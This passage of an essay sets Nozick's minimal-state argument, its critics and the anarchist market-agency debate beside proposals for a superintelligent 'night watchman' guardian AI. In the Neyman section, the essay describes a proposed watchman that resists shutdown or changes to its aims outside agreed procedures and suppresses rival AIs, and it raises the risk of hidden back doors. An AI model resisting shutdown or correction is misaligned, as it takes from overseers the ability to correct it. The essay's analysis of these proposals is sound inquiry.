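The association therefore has no right that individuals lack. It has more clients than anyone else, so more people have authorised it to act for them, but it has no right to remain dominant. Nozick compares it to a restaurant, which may serve and bill the people who choose to eat there but has no right to their business. Clients may leave, and rivals may try to overtake it. It may not stop people from joining or strengthening a rival merely because the rival might become dangerous, a limit connected with Nozick's views on preventive restraint. The association doesn't claim that only it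 can authorise force, so Nozick had to relax Weber's definition of the state to include it, and he sometimes called it only "a statelike entity".

The derivation also does not prove that people would be better off with a state. Nozick shows this with a game, simplified here, in which two people each decide whether to join a protective association.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
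| A stays out | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

The value of life in the state of nature when neither has joined is *x*. As long as *x* is less than 10, each does better by joining, whatever the other does. If *x* is 7, both join and get 5, although both would have got 7 by staying out. The state is then the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in the game of waiting and attacking an enforcer rescued the players from one. Nozick did not say that *x* is above 5, but nothing in his derivation rules it out. Even people who feared that the state would become a "Frankenstein monster" would each have a reason to join.

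### Mack's criticisms

Rothbard attacked the derivation in detail in a chapter republished in Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. The philosopher Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Nozick, is more sympathetic but also finds gaps in the derivation.

One gap in the derivation concerns evenly matched agencies that accept a common judge. Nozick describes the result as a single federal system, but the agencies may go on competing over prices and what their policies cover. Mack thinks there may be too much competition among them for the federation to count as a state. Similarly, countries do not become one country by accepting the rulings of an international court. If there is a real monopoly, however, clients lose the market pressure that kept prices down and quality up. Nozick's state has no legislature or elections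 to replace that pressure, and he doesn't mention a constitution, though Mack suggests an agency might adopt constitution-like limits on itself to attract clients.

Mack's most important criticism is that Nozick quietly weakens rights in chapter 4. In legal terms, if a property rule protects my claim to my car, nobody may take it without my consent. If only a liability rule protects it, someone may take it without asking, provided they pay me enough to leave me no worse off. Nozick begins the book as though rights had the stronger protection, that of a property rule. On Mack's reading, a right in chapter 4 guarantees only compensation by itself, and consent becomes necessary only when compensation would be impossible or very difficult.

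Nozick thought it would often be wrong to harm people without their consent, even with compensation. If people could break one another's arms for a fee, many would live in fear of it, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for that fear. Bargaining beforehand is also usually the best way to find a fair price. He held that neither reason applied to stopping risky punishers. When the association stops an independent, its clients only avoid a harm, like someone paying off a blackmailer, so the two sides have no gain to bargain over. Mack says Nozick seems simply to assume that the association's measures cause no fear. After answering the anarchist, Nozick returns to the stronger kind of right and uses it in chapter 7 to argue against taxing earnings.

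Nozick would probably have rejected part of Mack's reading. He distinguished payments under the principle of compensation from ordinary payments for violating someone's boundary, because the former cover only disadvantages and may leave the person worse off than before. But he did not derive the principle from anything more basic. Without Mack's reading, it is hard to see why the association may forbid the activity but must compensate the people it stops.

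The argument about unreliable procedures does not clearly fill the gap. Nozick moves from the claim that the tea-leaf reader acts wrongly to the claim that others may forbid her to act. Mack replies that people do many wrong things that nobody may forcibly prevent. Force is justified only if her action violates the client's rights or does something equivalent, which is what Nozick was trying to establish. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Mack points out that if clients do have a full right against unreliable procedures, the association could suppress those procedures without owing anything. The independents would then have no claim to protection, and the ultraminimal state would have no duty to become a minimal one.

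Mack also says that Nozick never asks what the association owes to a reliable agency that it shuts down for not having proved its reliability. Nozick does say that if the association delays a punishment to investigate the punisher's unfamiliar procedure, and the procedure turns out to be reliable, the association must fully compensate the punisher for the delay. He doesn't extend this requirement to an agency that has lost its whole business.

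The weaker kind of right would also allow more government than Nozick wanted. If taking people's money is permissible whenever they get something of equal value in return, a state could tax everyone and repay them in policing. When Mack put this argument to Nozick in about 1980 and asked whether he had foreseen it, Nozick said he had not.

### What would carry over to a guardian

If the derivation works, a guardian could be legitimate even if some people never consented to it. Suppose cities and companies bought protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases from several competing AI systems. One system proved far better, and the others' customers moved to it. It then stopped outsiders from using force against its clients on bad evidence, and gave those outsiders affordable protection against its clients. On Nozick's argument, a few holdouts' refusal to join would not make this guardian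 illegitimate. But it would have only the powers that its clients were entitled to give it.

The principle of compensation would also help determine whom the guardian had to compensate. A laboratory forbidden to run one dangerous experiment would resemble the manufacturer with other profitable processes, and the guardian would owe it nothing. A small country forbidden to retaliate against attackers would resemble the independent, and the guardian would owe it protection against the guardian's own clients, at a price the country could afford.

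Some of Nozick's rules would give a superintelligence more power than they give a security firm. He lets an association forbid procedures much riskier than its own. If human courts wrongly punished one defendant in a hundred and the guardian only one in a million, it could call all human courts unreliable and forbid them to punish its clients. A guardian meant to leave ordinary justice to national governments could then take it over without breaking Nozick's rule. But he also requires an enforcer to give people enough information to see that its procedure is reliable and fair. A guardian that could not explain its verdicts in a way people could check would fail this requirement, and people would be entitled to resist it, though they might be unable to.

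Mack's point about compensation also becomes more serious. A security firm can rarely afford to compensate people for overriding their rights, but a guardian that controlled great wealth might be able to pay almost everyone for almost anything. Widespread fear would count against allowing this, because Nozick treats it as a reason for requiring consent, and many people would be afraid of a superintelligence that could coerce them. Its defenders could not assume, as Nozick seems to have done for his association, that its measures would frighten nobody.

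### A history that never happened

Somebody would design a guardian of the kind people now propose, give it a mandate and put it in charge. It would not grow out of a market in protection, so there would be no invisible-hand explanation of how it came to rule.

Building a guardian deliberately would not by itself make it illegitimate. Nozick accepts that some people might deliberately settle on one agency because they expect everyone else to do the same, and says only that this would make the process less of an invisible-hand one. A company could likewise build a guardian with its own resources and offer its services to willing customers. A guardian would be harder to justify if two governments or a single laboratory imposed it on people who had never hired it, by means that no individual would have had a right to use. Its defenders could say only that the same guardian could have arisen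 permissibly.

Showing that a minimal state could arise by permissible steps was enough for Nozick's purpose, because the anarchist had said that a legitimate state could not exist. That possibility does much less to justify a particular guardian. If someone takes my car, it doesn't become theirs because I might have sold it to them. Possible histories are also too easy to construct. Nozick describes how an unconstrained democratic state, which he opposed, could arise by permissible steps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he then has to explain why a possible history supports the minimal state so much better.

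In chapter 9, Nozick tentatively suggested that a society is just if its actual history is just, and that its institutions are unjust if its actual history was unjust and no just history could have produced them. He also suggested that, in intermediate cases, institutions are more just the closer they come to the rights individuals already have. He would keep an institution that enforces only those rights, even if its origin was unjust, provided that people put right the particular wrongs done in creating it and left it free to develop from there.

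Some philosophers would give history an even smaller role. Mack, citing Paul (1979), considers a gang that builds up a powerful apparatus by murder and plunder, then suddenly converts to libertarianism and uses the apparatus only to protect people's rights. He thinks we should judge this state mainly by how it behaves now. A guardian with a bad origin could appeal to the same argument, but its legitimacy would then depend on its conduct, and Nozick's derivation would add little. Ralf Bader (2017) instead uses the possible history as a guide to repair. He argues that where real institutions grew partly out of injustice, people should reshape them into those that would have arisen justly. To apply this to a guardian, someone would have to show that people free to choose among protectors would have ended up with a guardian, and nobody knows whether they would have.

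Nozick's own remarks are the most favourable to an imposed guardian, since they might excuse its origin if it enforced only rights that people already had. But its makers would also have to compensate those they had wronged and let people change or replace it. His dominant association can lose its clients to a rival and has no right to prevent this. A guardian designed to stop anyone from ever building a second superintelligence would not meet the condition that people can replace it, even if its origin were faultless.

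## Proposals for a superintelligent night watchman

People who propose a superintelligent night watchman borrow Nozick's idea that an enforcer should have a short list of duties, but their lists all differ from Nozick's.

### A sketch from 2022

In August 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, wrote on Twitter that there ought to be a "night watchman Singleton" once the world was through the most dangerous period of AI development. A 2023 post, *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, collects his remarks. "Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. Dalrymple's would guarantee its citizens, who might include AIs, a basic level of security and do nothing more. Everyone could then have their own AI, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. The drawback was that a single failure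 of the watchman could be fatal.

Dalrymple also gave the watchman a goal in mathematical form. Each citizen has two scores, and both are zero at best. The score *b* falls below zero when someone violates the citizen's boundaries, which are roughly the limits of the body and of what the person controls. The score *r* falls below zero when the citizen has less than a baseline share of natural resources. The watchman tries to maximise

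*U* = the lowest *b* or *r* of any citizen,

so it always attends to whoever is worst off.

This differs from Nozick's minimal state, which enforces mostly negative rights, because a guaranteed share of resources looks like a positive right. The formula also sets a goal, whereas Nozick wanted a side constraint. In Nozick's mob case, suppose that a killing would lower the victim's *b* to −10, and that punishing an innocent person would prevent the killing but lower that person's *b* to −6. The punishment would raise *U* from −10 to −6, so under the formula the watchman should carry it out. In February 2023 Dalrymple described a watchman closer to Nozick's enforcer, which would perhaps only defend people's boundaries, "including those of aggressors".

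Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI and nanotechnology, was thinking about a similar watchman in 2022. One reader of a later proposal traced the idea to the "security services" in Drexler's earlier report on comprehensive AI services. That report describes many specialised AI systems doing the work that other writers assign to a single agent.

### Neyman's treaty between great powers

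Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, wrote *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* in mid-2025, after a week's visit to Forethought. He learned of the 2022 versions only later. Neyman assumes that people have more or less solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend, that the United States, China and perhaps others are racing towards superintelligence, and that the world will go from humans making most of the important decisions to having superintelligence within a year or two. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If only a few do, a government that is falling behind might start a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

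Several readers thought that alignment was too much to assume. One asked why anyone who had solved alignment would settle for a watchman, when they could build a superintelligence that made everyone flourish. Neyman wants to stop at a watchman so that people can settle the larger questions later, when they are wiser and under less pressure.

The watchman would probably be the central part of a treaty between the United States and China. The major powers would first agree on a written list of its duties, like the specifications that AI companies write for their models. They would then observe the training closely enough to be sure that the AI had learned those duties and that nobody had given it a hidden back door. Neyman thinks a result about half as good is realistic, with the powers trusting the process mostly but not entirely. But partial trust may not be enough when the system can disarm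 any country on Earth. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a back door would be accepting a 10 per cent chance of total defeat by its rival. It might still sign if it thought its chances in an open race were worse.

The watchman's main duty is to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophes. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion would fail because the watchman was far more powerful. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. It would need to watch the world closely enough to notice such plans while intruding as little as possible. Neyman guesses that bioterrorism would be harder to detect than an invasion, but not very hard.

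Other superintelligences are the greatest threat to the watchman's position, so it would either stop people from training them or audit them. Countries might resent this limit on their own AI. The watchman would therefore keep improving itself, and as it grew stronger it could safely let others build stronger systems too. Neyman suggests it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It would then not depend on anyone for a budget, whereas parliaments have often restrained kings by controlling their money. It would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its makers had agreed in advance.

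The watchman would also have three duties that have less to do with keeping the peace: blocking premature claims to space, preventing other kinds of permanent lock-in such as dictatorships enforced by AI, and forbidding underhanded bargaining. To explain the rule on space, Neyman imagines that England signed a treaty in 1700 giving the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for everything in the Milky Way except the Earth. Nobody should honour such a treaty today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not understand how much they were giving away. In the example of underhanded bargaining, the United States threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal.

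No list of duties will cover every case. Neyman suggests that a panel of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers could settle unclear cases, as courts do with statutes. The watchman could also settle them itself, by simulating what a chosen panel would agree on or by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength. The major powers would have to reach a consensus to change the watchman's duties or retire it.

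If countries refused to give the watchman enough force, it might rely on diplomacy instead, in which case it would no longer be a guardian. Neyman also considers separate American and Chinese watchmen, and a conventional treaty for a world in which AI develops more gradually and people do not fully trust it.

### How much the treaty would lock in

Neyman claims that the watchman would lock in almost nothing because its role is so limited. It wouldn't decide who gets the universe, and it would let countries form a world government if they did so without coercion. The one risk Neyman spells out is that rules naming the United States and China might leave those countries with a special role long after they had ceased to matter, as if an old treaty still gave great power to the Vatican.

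A reader of the post raised a more difficult problem. What countries can get from a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, and today the last resort is war. If the watchman forbids war, negotiations need another fallback. On Earth, that could be existing property rights without war. But nobody owns most of space, so the treaty's drafters would have to choose a fallback for it. Their choice would shape every later bargain and decide in advance some of the questions that the watchman was supposed to postpone.

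The amendment rule has a similar effect. If a change needs a consensus of the major powers, any one of them can block changes to a rule that suits it, and the watchman will stop the others from overturning the rule by force. Another reader pointed out that Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them, and that the rest of the world almost completely ignored it. Bad agreements of that kind lapse because other countries are strong enough to disregard them, but no country would be strong enough to do so if the watchman enforced them.

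Neyman's two objections to the treaty of 1700 also apply to the treaty that would create the watchman. The governments that signed it could not speak for later generations, and they would know little about the world they were binding. The watchman would lock in much less than a superintelligence that distributed the universe's resources, and people could in principle retire it. But it would still lock in more than "almost nothing", because it would settle who can change the rules and take away the usual means of defying them.

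### From a space supplement to a watchman on every probe

The proposal for watchmen in space began as a single sentence in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on 9 July. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. *Introducing Plan A* mentions more than a dozen supplements that fill in the details.

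One of them deals with the government of space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, the team took this material out of the main text partly because it worried about how readers in Washington would react. The supplement envisages permanent, tradable property rights over resources in space. It suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a nightwatchman to enforce these rights and stop the colony from seizing others' resources.

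Forethought turned this sentence into a proposal on 26 August 2026. It credits earlier versions to Avi Parrack, who outlined one in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, and to people around the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford.

Forethought starts from the difficulty of punishing aggressors across great distances. If an aggressor conquers an inhabited galaxy, nearby galaxies may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Even then, each would rather use its resources to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, the time a ship needed to sail from England to Australia. Light takes more than four years, about seventeen times as long, to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

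Over these distances the chance of punishment is close to zero, so even a huge penalty might not deter anyone. Forethought concludes that the enforcer has to be present and prevent violations.

Forethought grants that letting each star system defend itself might prevent conquest if defence is easier than attack, but identifies three other harms that a single rogue system could cause. It could join a race to grab resources in which much of the prize was wasted. It could create suffering on an astronomical scale within its own borders, where nobody else could reach. And it might destroy everyone else, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, thinks there is roughly a 25 per cent chance that a fully developed technology could trigger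 it deliberately.

Because of these dangers, each watchman would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, or at least 10¹⁵ systems in all. If each system's watchman had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about a thousand would fail. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be well below one, so each watchman's chance of failing would have to be well below one in 10¹⁵. It hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proved to meet a specification, might achieve this. Such a proof only shows that the software meets its specification, though, and this specification would have to describe every forbidden way of using a star's resources.

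### What the watchmen in space would do

Each watchman would remain stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor heavy industry and new superintelligences, audit the use of computing power, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot reproduce themselves, since they pose no threat. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves as they liked.

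The watchman could also enforce contracts between distant systems. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to create pleasure, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. Earl can't tell from Earth whether Andy is running them. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A watchman in each place could check that both keep the agreement and compel them if they don't. The watchman might also collect taxes to pay for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

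Everyone could vote to add prohibitions to the common code, and the watchmen would update themselves when they received the results. Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually prevent any message from reaching the most distant settlements. Their watchmen would continue to enforce the last version they had received, regardless of what the people there thought of it.

Forethought admits that its proposal has serious drawbacks. Unlike Neyman, Forethought plainly calls its proposal a lock-in event, though it thinks this may be close to the least lock-in that would prevent catastrophe. The surveillance would also be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility, and some people would value such a future less because of it.

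Every watchman could also have the same bug. Engineers could reduce this risk by using several different designs, but each extra design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every watchman is flawed. With ten, the chance that all the designs are flawed is almost zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 9.6 per cent. Using several designs is safer if the main worry is that the watchmen will turn on people everywhere, but a single design is safer if one unguarded system could destroy all the others.

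Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, since most lives may be lived after that point. It concedes that no one would then be left to stop a cruel government from creating enormous suffering in its own galaxy.

Forethought does not trust present governments with this power because surveillance built to catch terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought thinks people will probably learn to build provably secure AI with a precisely limited task, but writes that without strong guarantees of that kind, "we would probably oppose it".

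### The duties compared with Nozick's

| Duty | Nozick's minimal state | Neyman's watchman | Forethought's watchmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop aggression | Against any person | Invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism | Seizing other systems' resources, destroying the universe |
| Keep the monopoly on force | Yes | Yes, by blocking or auditing rival superintelligences | Yes, in each star system |
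| Deal with ordinary crime | Yes | No, national governments do | No, colonies do |
| Enforce contracts | Yes | Not listed | Between star systems, if the parties ask |
| Restrict early expansion into space | No | Yes | Yes, by controlling departing probes |
| Forbid underhanded bargaining | Only force and fraud | Yes | Not listed |
| Prevent permanent political lock-in | No | Yes | Not listed |
| Prevent astronomical suffering | Only where someone violates rights | Not listed | Yes |
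| Collect taxes | To pay for protection | No, but it may earn money | Possibly, for public goods |

The two watchmen most resemble Nozick's minimal state in stopping aggression and keeping a monopoly on force. Even their monopoly goes further than Nozick did, since both would have to stop people from building a rival merely because it might become dangerous.

The watchmen leave ordinary crime to others, so their task is narrower than that of Nozick's minimal state. Nozick requires a state to protect everyone in its territory, and a state that ignored murder would not do that, so neither watchman is a minimal state by itself. Each is more like a layer of enforcement above other governments, relying on them to do most of the protecting.

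Nozick's view of blackmail gives some support to the rule against underhanded bargaining. He thought a blackmailer could legitimately charge only for what he gave up by keeping silent. If the United States wanted to publish the drawings only to extract a concession, it would give up nothing by holding them back, so it could charge nothing. But Neyman's rule covers underhanded tactics in general, and one reader objected that nearly all negotiation uses leverage. Nozick's theory does not support taxes for scientific research, because he rejected taxing people for anything beyond protection.

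### Protecting states instead of persons

Neyman's watchman protects mainly states, but Nozick holds that a state has only the rights that individuals could give it. A country's residents may defend themselves against an invader, and their government may do it for them, but a government that attacks its own residents cannot appeal to that right.

Suppose a government imprisons a thousand peaceful critics, and a neighbour sends troops to free them. On Nozick's theory, the government has violated a thousand people's rights. A watchman that protects states would allow the arrests but stop the troops. Neyman's watchman would prevent genocide and dictatorships entrenched by AI, but most repression involves neither. Every existing government also taxes people for more than their protection, which Nozick thought violated their rights, so by his standard the watchman would be protecting governments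 that violate rights from one another.

Consent also works differently for governments. A person can waive their own rights but not a stranger's, while governments regularly make agreements that give up other people's safety. Neyman accepts, with regret, that the treaty might have to make an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign. More than 20 million people would then lose the watchman's protection through a bargain between other parties. Neyman's precedent for such compromises is the United States Constitution. To secure a union of the states, its drafters settled a dispute over the slave trade by barring Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the enslaved people harmed by this compromise had no say in it.

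Equality is also lost if the watchman settles unclear cases through bargains weighted by each power's strength. In Nozick's theory, a weak person has the same rights as a strong one, and a protective agency that decided cases by its clients' strength would fail at its job.

Protecting states still has practical advantages. A watchman that looks for armies and engineered viruses does not need to monitor most homes, and governments are more likely to accept an enforcer that doesn't judge how they treat their citizens. But defenders of such a watchman would need a theory of what states owe one another, which Nozick did not supply.

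Dalrymple's version focuses more on individual people. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that the boundaries he has in mind are mainly those of humans, though nations and institutions may have them to some degree. A single murder anywhere would lower his watchman's score, so it could not leave murder to the national police when they failed to prevent it. It would therefore have to watch people much more closely than Neyman's would.

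## The anarchist case for several protectors

Nearly every proposal for a superintelligent night watchman gives overwhelming force to a single system. Individualist anarchists would call that the basic mistake. They accept the rights Nozick starts from and agree that people need police, courts and defence, but they want several protective agencies to compete to sell these services in the same territory, much as insurers do now. Their case depends on whether an agency would ever be justified in shutting out honest rivals, and on whether those rivals would last if nobody shut them out.

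### Honest competitors

The moral argument is older than Nozick's book. In 1969 Roy Childs, an American libertarian, wrote an open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state but also held that nobody may initiate force. Childs asked what the state should do about a service that competes with it and attacks nobody. If the state closes the service down, it initiates force, and if it leaves the service alone, it gives up its monopoly and becomes one firm among several. Rand responded by cancelling Childs's subscription to her newsletter. Warren (2026) recounts the episode in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* and reads Nozick's derivation as the detailed answer that Rand and her followers never gave.

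Nozick answered that the dominant association may stop independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because these put the clients at risk, provided it compensates the independents. Rothbard rejected this in a critique first published in 1977, which Mises Daily carries in its later book version. He held that people may use force only against someone who is committing an overt act of aggression. An agency with careless courts might one day punish an innocent client, but until it tries to, it has attacked nobody. Rothbard also argued that the association is itself a risk, because a monopoly judges every complaint about itself and loses no customers when it becomes careless. He concluded that the independents have as good a right to forbid its activities as it has to forbid theirs.

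Rothbard went too far when he accused Nozick's protective association of outlawing arbitration between non-clients, because the association does not interfere in their disputes. His objection is stronger when a client of the association has a dispute with a customer of a small agency whose courts are as good as the association's.

Mack gives the best reply on Nozick's behalf, in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary. He argues that the association must leave alone agencies that pose very little risk and may suppress, without compensation, those that pose a great deal. It may also stop agencies in between if it pays them. Mack compares these agencies to a dead tree that has a 10 per cent chance of falling on the house next door in a storm. The risk may be too small to make the tree's owner pay for its removal but too large for the neighbour to have to accept. The neighbour may then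 insist on removing the tree but has to pay some or all of the bill.

Mack relies on a right to assurance when a small agency has equally good courts, because such an agency falls outside the middle range. The association may demand evidence that a rival's procedures are sound, inspect them regularly and veto those it finds too risky. An agency that agrees to this becomes something like a branch of the association, and the association may treat one that refuses as unreliable. The small agency has the same right to inspect the association but is too weak to exercise it. Mack likens the two agencies to people who notice an abandoned $20 note on the pavement. Both are free to take it, and the slower one has no complaint. In a footnote he wonders whether the stronger agency is more like someone who pushes the other person aside to reach the note. That seems the better comparison, because picking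 up a note uses no force against anyone, while taking control of a rival's courts does. Mack also worries that a firm with the power to decide which competitors are reliable enough to trade would use that power to protect its profits.

Rothbard proposed instead that the association and the small agency choose an arbitrator in advance. They could also inspect each other, which would give both the assurance that Nozick thinks they may demand. Nozick would count agencies with such an agreement as parts of a single federal system. Rothbard objected that, under this definition, every peaceful settlement becomes a step towards a state. Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, remarked that one might as well lump all food growers together and say they have a monopoly of food. If mutual inspection can provide enough assurance, the moral argument for a single enforcer is much weaker.

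### From the minimal state back to anarchy

Rothbard also objected that no state had ever arisen in the way Nozick described. He argued that every state whose origins historians can trace began in violence, and he quoted Thomas Paine, who thought the first king was probably "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". Rothbard concluded that Nozick should call for abolishing all existing states and wait to see whether a minimal state grows up in their place. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, agreed about the history but pointed out that Nozick did not mean his account as history.

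Bader gives a fuller reply, that people should reshape present institutions into those that would have arisen justly. But Warren shows that this makes Nozick's task harder, because Nozick now has to show that a dominant association would have arisen, not merely that it could have. Warren thinks stalemates between agencies, or stable markets with several of them, would have been more likely.

Childs went further, using Nozick's own rules to argue that a minimal state would dissolve. A new agency copies the state's procedures and lets the state observe its trials. The state can't call these procedures too risky without condemning its own, so it has to let the agency operate. But the state has costs that the newcomer doesn't, because it compensates people whose risky methods it has forbidden and pays to watch the newcomer. Suppose protection costs 30 a year per client and these extra costs add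 5. The newcomer can then charge 30 while the state charges 35, and clients begin to leave. To compete, the state stops paying compensation, which makes it an ultraminimal state again, and the people it used to compensate join the newcomer. Other agencies follow. Once they have good records, the state finds it cheaper to make agreements with them than to spy on them, and it becomes one agency among many.

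Childs called all these steps permissible, but on Nozick's terms the state may not stop paying the compensation it owes just because business is bad. The argument still works if the order of the steps changes. Once everyone can use cheap, reliable agencies, the ban on risky methods does less harm to the people it affects, so the state owes them less.

A more serious difficulty is that clients may not leave to save 5 a year. If Nozick was right that an agency's value depends on its strength relative to its rivals, people would pay extra to stay with the strongest agency, and the newcomer would never get started. The economics of protection therefore determine whether permissible steps lead towards a state or away from one.

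### Whether protection is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier ends up serving because its advantage grows with its size. Rothbard saw no sign of this in protection. When he wrote, the United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators and many private guard companies, and no single firm was taking over. He also cited the medieval fairs of Champagne, where courts run by merchants, nobles and the Church competed for business. In Ireland, he said, rival jurists and protection agencies coexisted for a thousand years until Cromwell's conquest. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Nozick, he also argued that if protection were a natural monopoly, at least a few states should have grown out of voluntary subscriptions, and that none did.

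This evidence is not very strong. Modern arbitrators and guards work under a state that enforces awards and punishes guards who turn to robbery. The counts of Champagne protected the fairs. Ireland had kings, and a foreign state eventually conquered it. Rothbard's history of states founded by conquest also weakens his own case. If nearly every state began that way, Nozick's account of a peaceful origin is false, but protectors without a monopoly have also usually failed to stop somebody who wanted one.

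In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), the economist David Friedman gave an influential account of why competing agencies would keep the peace with one another. Fighting is expensive, and an agency has to pass the cost on to its customers. Two agencies that expect their clients to quarrel would therefore agree beforehand on a private court and the rules it would apply. Customers choosing an agency would in effect be choosing laws as well as protection.

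Suppose two evenly matched agencies dispute 100 in damages. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the 100 and spends 80, so each expects to lose 30. If each pays 5 to an arbitrator who is equally likely to favour either side, each expects to gain 45. Self-interest is therefore enough to make both prefer arbitration, as long as they are roughly equal in strength and fighting is costly for both.

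In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that agencies able to keep the peace in this way would also be able to form a cartel, a group of firms that agree not to compete. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, he calls protection a network industry, in which firms must cooperate with their competitors to have anything to sell. Shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war with another, but nobody wants a protective agency whose decisions other agencies ignore. Agencies that arbitrate with one another can therefore ruin any agency they exclude. They need this power against outlaws, such as a firm that attracts criminals by promising never to hand them over for trial. But they could also use it against an honest newcomer that charges less, and then divide up the territory and start taxing people.

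Friedman expected there to be too many agencies for such a conspiracy. Cowen replied that the number of police forces matters less than the number of bodies that can give a final verdict. If there were too many agencies to collude, there would also be too many to organise the punishment of outlaws.

The economist Bryan Caplan rejects this last step in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). He points out that an agency gains by refusing to deal with outlaws, who might cheat it or kill its staff, so it will refuse no matter what other agencies do. But it loses by refusing to deal with an honest newcomer, because it gives up a useful agreement to benefit the whole industry. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, base their reply to Cowen on this difference between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that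 does not.

### Five agencies and a sixth

Suppose five established agencies are deciding whether to boycott a sixth. If the sixth is an outlaw, an agency that makes an agreement with it gains 4 by avoiding fights but loses 7 when the outlaw breaks the agreement. Each of the five is therefore better off by 3 if it boycotts the outlaw, whatever the others do.

If the sixth agency is honest and cheap, an agency that arbitrates with it still saves 4. But each agency that does so also helps the newcomer win customers, which lowers the profits of each of the five by 2. The table shows what one agency gains or loses.

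| How many of the other four deal with the newcomer | This agency boycotts | This agency deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Two | −4 | −2 |
| All four | −8 | −6 |

In every row, an agency gets 2 more by dealing with the newcomer than by boycotting it. All five therefore deal with it and get −6 each, although they would have got 0 each if they had all boycotted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the public benefits from it because the agencies' failure to cooperate keeps prices down.

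Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration. But they argue that an arbitration network already has much of what collusion requires, including membership rules, a way to choose arbitrators and a way to expel members who ignore verdicts. The network could refuse to admit the newcomer and expel any member that deals with it. If membership is worth 10 to an agency, a chance of expulsion above one in five makes the expected loss greater than the gain of 2.

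The network could also stop hiring arbitrators who take the newcomer's cases, which would make secret deals easier to detect. An agency that gave way to the newcomer might also lose customers to a tougher rival. If it lost 3 in this way, it would be worse off for dealing with the newcomer, and the boycott would be self-enforcing. Cowen and Sutter add that a network could change its members' laws by threatening to expel them. If most agencies banned drugs, they could force a more permissive agency to ban them too.

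But expulsion also hurts the four agencies that carry it out, because each loses arbitration with a useful partner. Each would rather leave that to the others, so Caplan's distinction applies to punishing a member as well. And if two of the five leave together, they and the newcomer form a network of three against the remaining three. The threat of expulsion could work for years and then fail quickly once a few members stopped believing it.

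Some real networks have become cartels and others have not. According to Cowen and Sutter, American colleges set up the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. In 1952 it began to punish colleges that paid their players, and a rival association failed to break the cartel. Medieval merchant guilds organised boycotts of cities whose princes had robbed traders, and then often kept new merchants out. Caplan cites Visa and Mastercard, which compete although each is a network of banks, and the American Economic Association, which doesn't seem to have enforced any collusion over hiring. Cowen and Sutter's broadest evidence is that governments exist almost everywhere, but if most governments began in conquest, this doesn't show that arbitration leads to monopolies on force.

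*Law as a Regulated Private Good* (Hanson, 2000) proposes a compromise in which private firms would supply and enforce law, while a central government would only defend the country and stop the firms from colluding. Hanson argues that even a small chance of severe collusion is enough to put most people off fully private law. But this government would need enough force to defeat the firms if they combined, and Hanson relies on public opinion to confine it to its two tasks. A superintelligence given the same job might be able to ignore public opinion.

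### Several AI protectors

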